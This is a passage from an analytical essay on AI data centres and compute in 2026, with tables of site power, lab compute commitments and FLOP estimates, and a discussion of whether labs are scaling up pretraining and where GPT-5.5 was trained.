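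| Site | Owner or main users | Power in late 2026 | Planned power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | Amazon Trainium |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | over 350 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) | Nvidia Blackwell |
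| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW (2028) | – |
| Hyperion | Meta | – | 1,632 MW (2028) | – |

Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The current figure for Fairwater comes from Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* and dates from early 2026, so the site may have grown since.

These sites went up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, began clearing land for the site in February 2025, had about 110,000 GB200 chips running by October and reached 946 MW the following June. Which site is largest also changes often. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Atlanta, which OpenAI also uses, was the largest in October 2025, and Meta's Prometheus was for a few weeks in early 2026.

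Google has plenty of compute, although none of its sites is among the five largest planned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each lab's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would offer the same computing speed. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had access to about 1.58 million, mostly Google's own TPUs, though the true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI had access to 1.74 million and Anthropic to 1.19 million.

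OpenAI has secured far more computing capacity than it operates. In January 2025 it committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already passed that goal, with more than 3 GW added in 90 days. "Securing" capacity mostly means signing contracts for it, and OpenAI's whole fleet came to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

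Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing in early November 2026. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $214 billion of the original $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

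Anthropic's spending goes to many suppliers. It has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers an October version of the filing, which has a smaller total and may not include all the same agreements. It reports deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic alone. Anthropic is also buying Google's TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which expects Anthropic to need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). Anthropic's entire fleet was about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

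### What one gigawatt could train

If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips. Suppose each can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, pretraining achieves 35 percent of that speed, and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

500,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP

The chip figures are well supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a GB200 at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100-equivalents. That is 5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and half as many with the 16-bit numbers that the calculation assumes. Utilisation is less certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed between 15 and 35 percent for pretraining in the final runs of two Chinese companies. They chose a low range because those companies' chips have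 slower memory and connections than the H100, so 35 percent is a reasonable assumption for a leading American lab, but not a cautious one.

| Assumption changed | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 2,090 watts per chip | 3.3 × 10^27 |
| The gigawatt also has to power cooling (20 to 40 percent extra) | 2.4 to 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 15 percent utilisation | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit numbers, same utilisation | 6.8 × 10^27 |

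Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the same 35 percent utilisation, that is 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, with about 2.3 × 10^26 in the middle of both ranges. A gigawatt cluster could do about 15 times as much pretraining as GPT-4.5 had, or 7 to 32 times at the extremes of the estimates. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 15 times the compute removes about 38 percent of the reducible loss.

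Hardly any model released so far can have been trained on a gigawatt cluster. In early November 2026, New Carlisle was the only site over a gigawatt, and Colossus 2 had been close to a gigawatt only since June. The gigawatt sites are evidence of what the labs expect. If anyone uses them for pretraining, the results will mostly appear in 2027.

### How the labs divide their chips

It is hard to infer what the labs expect from pretraining from what they spend on compute, because most of the money doesn't go to final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on inference, or running finished models for users. Only about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development budget, paid for the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest of that budget went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased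 models and basic research. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese companies, with final runs taking 23 percent of research and development spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

Inference has since taken a larger share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. It puts Anthropic's spending that year at about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference.

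If final runs still get a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, they get about 5 percent of its fleet. Five percent of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for a year, could do about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly four times the estimate for GPT-4.5. This treats shares of spending as shares of chips, which is only roughly right. OpenAI's pretraining runs could therefore grow several times larger even if no one at the company became more confident in pretraining. The fleet's computing speed grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and a constant share of it would have grown as fast.

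The share of its chips that a lab commits to one run is a better measure of how much it believes in larger pretraining. GPT-4.5 was a large commitment by that measure. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2024, it had around 210,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of the run, and the run would have occupied about 30 percent of them for four months. The same share of its chips at the start of 2026 would have produced a run of about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. An OpenAI run much smaller than that in early 2026 would have been a smaller commitment than GPT-4.5, even if it used a record amount of compute.

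Anthropic appears to have trained most of its recent models on a small share of its chips, even while it was signing some of the largest computing contracts in history. Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Each of those would have needed at most 37,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 3 percent of the fleet that Anthropic had at the start of the year. Mythos would have needed about 31 percent of that fleet for the same period if Greenblatt's estimate of 10^27 FLOP is right.

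Spending by the whole industry is even weaker evidence of what the labs expect. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the rest belongs to companies that don't train frontier models.

### What OpenAI trained at Abilene

Abilene has the strongest claim of any site to have produced a new base model, because OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 "was trained at our flagship Stargate site", though it did not say which stage of training. Five days earlier, in SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) had written about a similar claim by OpenAI and Nvidia, which concerned a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips. They said that this "training" was "post-training (RL) only" and that the companies had chosen their words precisely. According to Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing*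 (2026), SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had pretrained the base model on Hopper chips, the older generation that includes the H100.

Sam Altman's remarks fit either account. On 11 March he told an infrastructure conference that OpenAI was training at Abilene "what I think will be the best model in the world", according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Later that month The Information reported that Spud, the model later released as GPT-5.5, had finished pretraining. Altman could have been describing the last weeks of pretraining or reinforcement learning on a finished base model. Reinforcement learning seems more likely, since GPT-5.5 came out only six weeks after he spoke.

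Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the opening date of each pair of buildings, so readers can check whether the site was big enough. The last column assumes 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation.

| From | Power | H100-equivalents | Possible FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| December 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
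| May 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| September 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the September 2026 figure, but the dates for May and November are Epoch AI's estimates. Between late September 2025 and the start of March 2026, the site could have done about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Abilene was therefore large enough to pretrain Spud, but it may not have been reliable enough. A fault in one rack can interrupt a whole pretraining run, and a month before the first building opened, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that GB200 systems were unreliable.

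SemiAnalysis gave no source, but its account is more specific than OpenAI's and doesn't contradict it. OpenAI would also have had good reason to say so if its new flagship site had pretrained its new flagship model. Abilene's first big job was therefore probably reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had supposedly replaced larger pretraining. If so, GPT-5.5 is evidence that OpenAI wanted a new base model, but not that it needed a giant new cluster to pretrain one.

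Later models may be different, because the Abilene site doubled in size in May and kept growing. If OpenAI pretrained its next large base model there over the summer, the site could have supplied up to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about six times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Even on generous assumptions, that is only about a seventh of the roughly 10^28 FLOP that GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed to reach a loss of 0.76, so the site's growth alone can't explain the fall in loss.

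### Signs in the sites and the contracts

Statements that tie a particular site to pretraining are hard to find. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models", and OpenAI lists stronger models, reliable service and lower costs together as reasons for needing compute. Nvidia called pretraining the "bedrock of intelligence" when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (Eassa, *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*), but it has a commercial interest because it sells the chips.

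The concentration of computing power at single sites is the best argument from the buildings themselves. A lab can serve customers from many medium-sized sites, but all the chips in a pretraining run have to combine their results at every step. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that labs without a large enough site would have to spread a run over several, which is less efficient. Putting a gigawatt in one place therefore keeps open the option of a single enormous run. The plans also roughly match the trend in the size of training runs. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that would take about 2 GW, slightly less than Microsoft plans for Fairwater in 2028.

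But big sites have other advantages. A company needs only one set of permits, one substation and one construction crew, and it can divide the finished building among many jobs. Google had one of the two largest fleets in 2025 and made what it called a drastic jump in pretraining without any of the largest sites.

Colossus 2 does not fit well with the view that these sites are for pretraining. xAI had more compute in one place than almost anyone else, and some people expected it to attempt the first run of 10^27 FLOP. Instead, SpaceX rents part of the site to Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Anthropic also uses the older Colossus 1. The tenants could be pretraining models there, but a company that expected the biggest returns from its own giant run would be reluctant to rent out the space. Shih (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate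 data centre in Abilene* that OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand further at Abilene. This is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI is building a site in New Mexico that will be twice as large.

Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of the customer demand it expects than of its plans for training. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, and it tells investors that it wants to improve that ratio. The $70.7 billion due within a year is about three times its annual rate of compute spending in that quarter, and a company might well commit to that much if it expected sales to triple. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows the demand, and that it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still pay its bills. 22V Research expects the share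 of Anthropic's compute that generates revenue to rise.

The commitments show that Anthropic expects its models to keep attracting far more customers, which it could hardly expect if it thought they were about to stop improving. But the commitments don't show which stage of training it expects the improvement to come from.

### Memory and the size of a model

The new hardware also gave labs a reason to pretrain larger models even if their beliefs had not changed. To generate each token, the chips running a model have to read parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. They can save time by reading each parameter once and using it for hundreds of conversations simultaneously. But each conversation also takes up memory, because the chips store intermediate results for all the text the model has already processed. The more memory is left after storing the parameters,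 the more conversations the chips can serve each time they read them.

Suppose a model has 8 trillion total parameters, stored at one byte each, and a long conversation takes 10 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of the older servers with eight H100s have 10.2 terabytes in total, which leaves room for about 220 conversations after the model is loaded. One rack of 72 GB300 chips has faster links and 20.7 terabytes, which leaves room for over 1,200. A model that was too expensive to serve in 2024 could therefore be an ordinary product in 2026.

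Labs seem to design models around the machines that will run them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. Kan and colleagues noticed that the model just fits in a server with eight of Nvidia's H20 chips.

Racks of 72 chips speed up text generation, so they help most with serving customers and with reinforcement learning. Pretraining gains less from them, since labs pretrained GPT-4 and its successors on clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers. OpenAI's choice of these racks for Abilene therefore fits SemiAnalysis's account of what OpenAI did there. A lab could also have held the same opinion of pretraining in 2024 and 2026 but trained a very large model only in 2026, once it had the racks to make use of one.

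Memory could soon become a problem again. With 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a lab would train a model with about 5.3 trillion active parameters on 106 trillion tokens. Even with only eight total parameters for every active one, far fewer than DeepSeek or Microsoft AI uses, the model would have over 42 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up slightly more memory than a GB300 rack has, even before counting the memory needed for conversations. A model with 1.1 trillion active parameters would fit easily, but training it with the same compute would take about 530 trillion tokens, nearly 18 times as many as Microsoft AI used.
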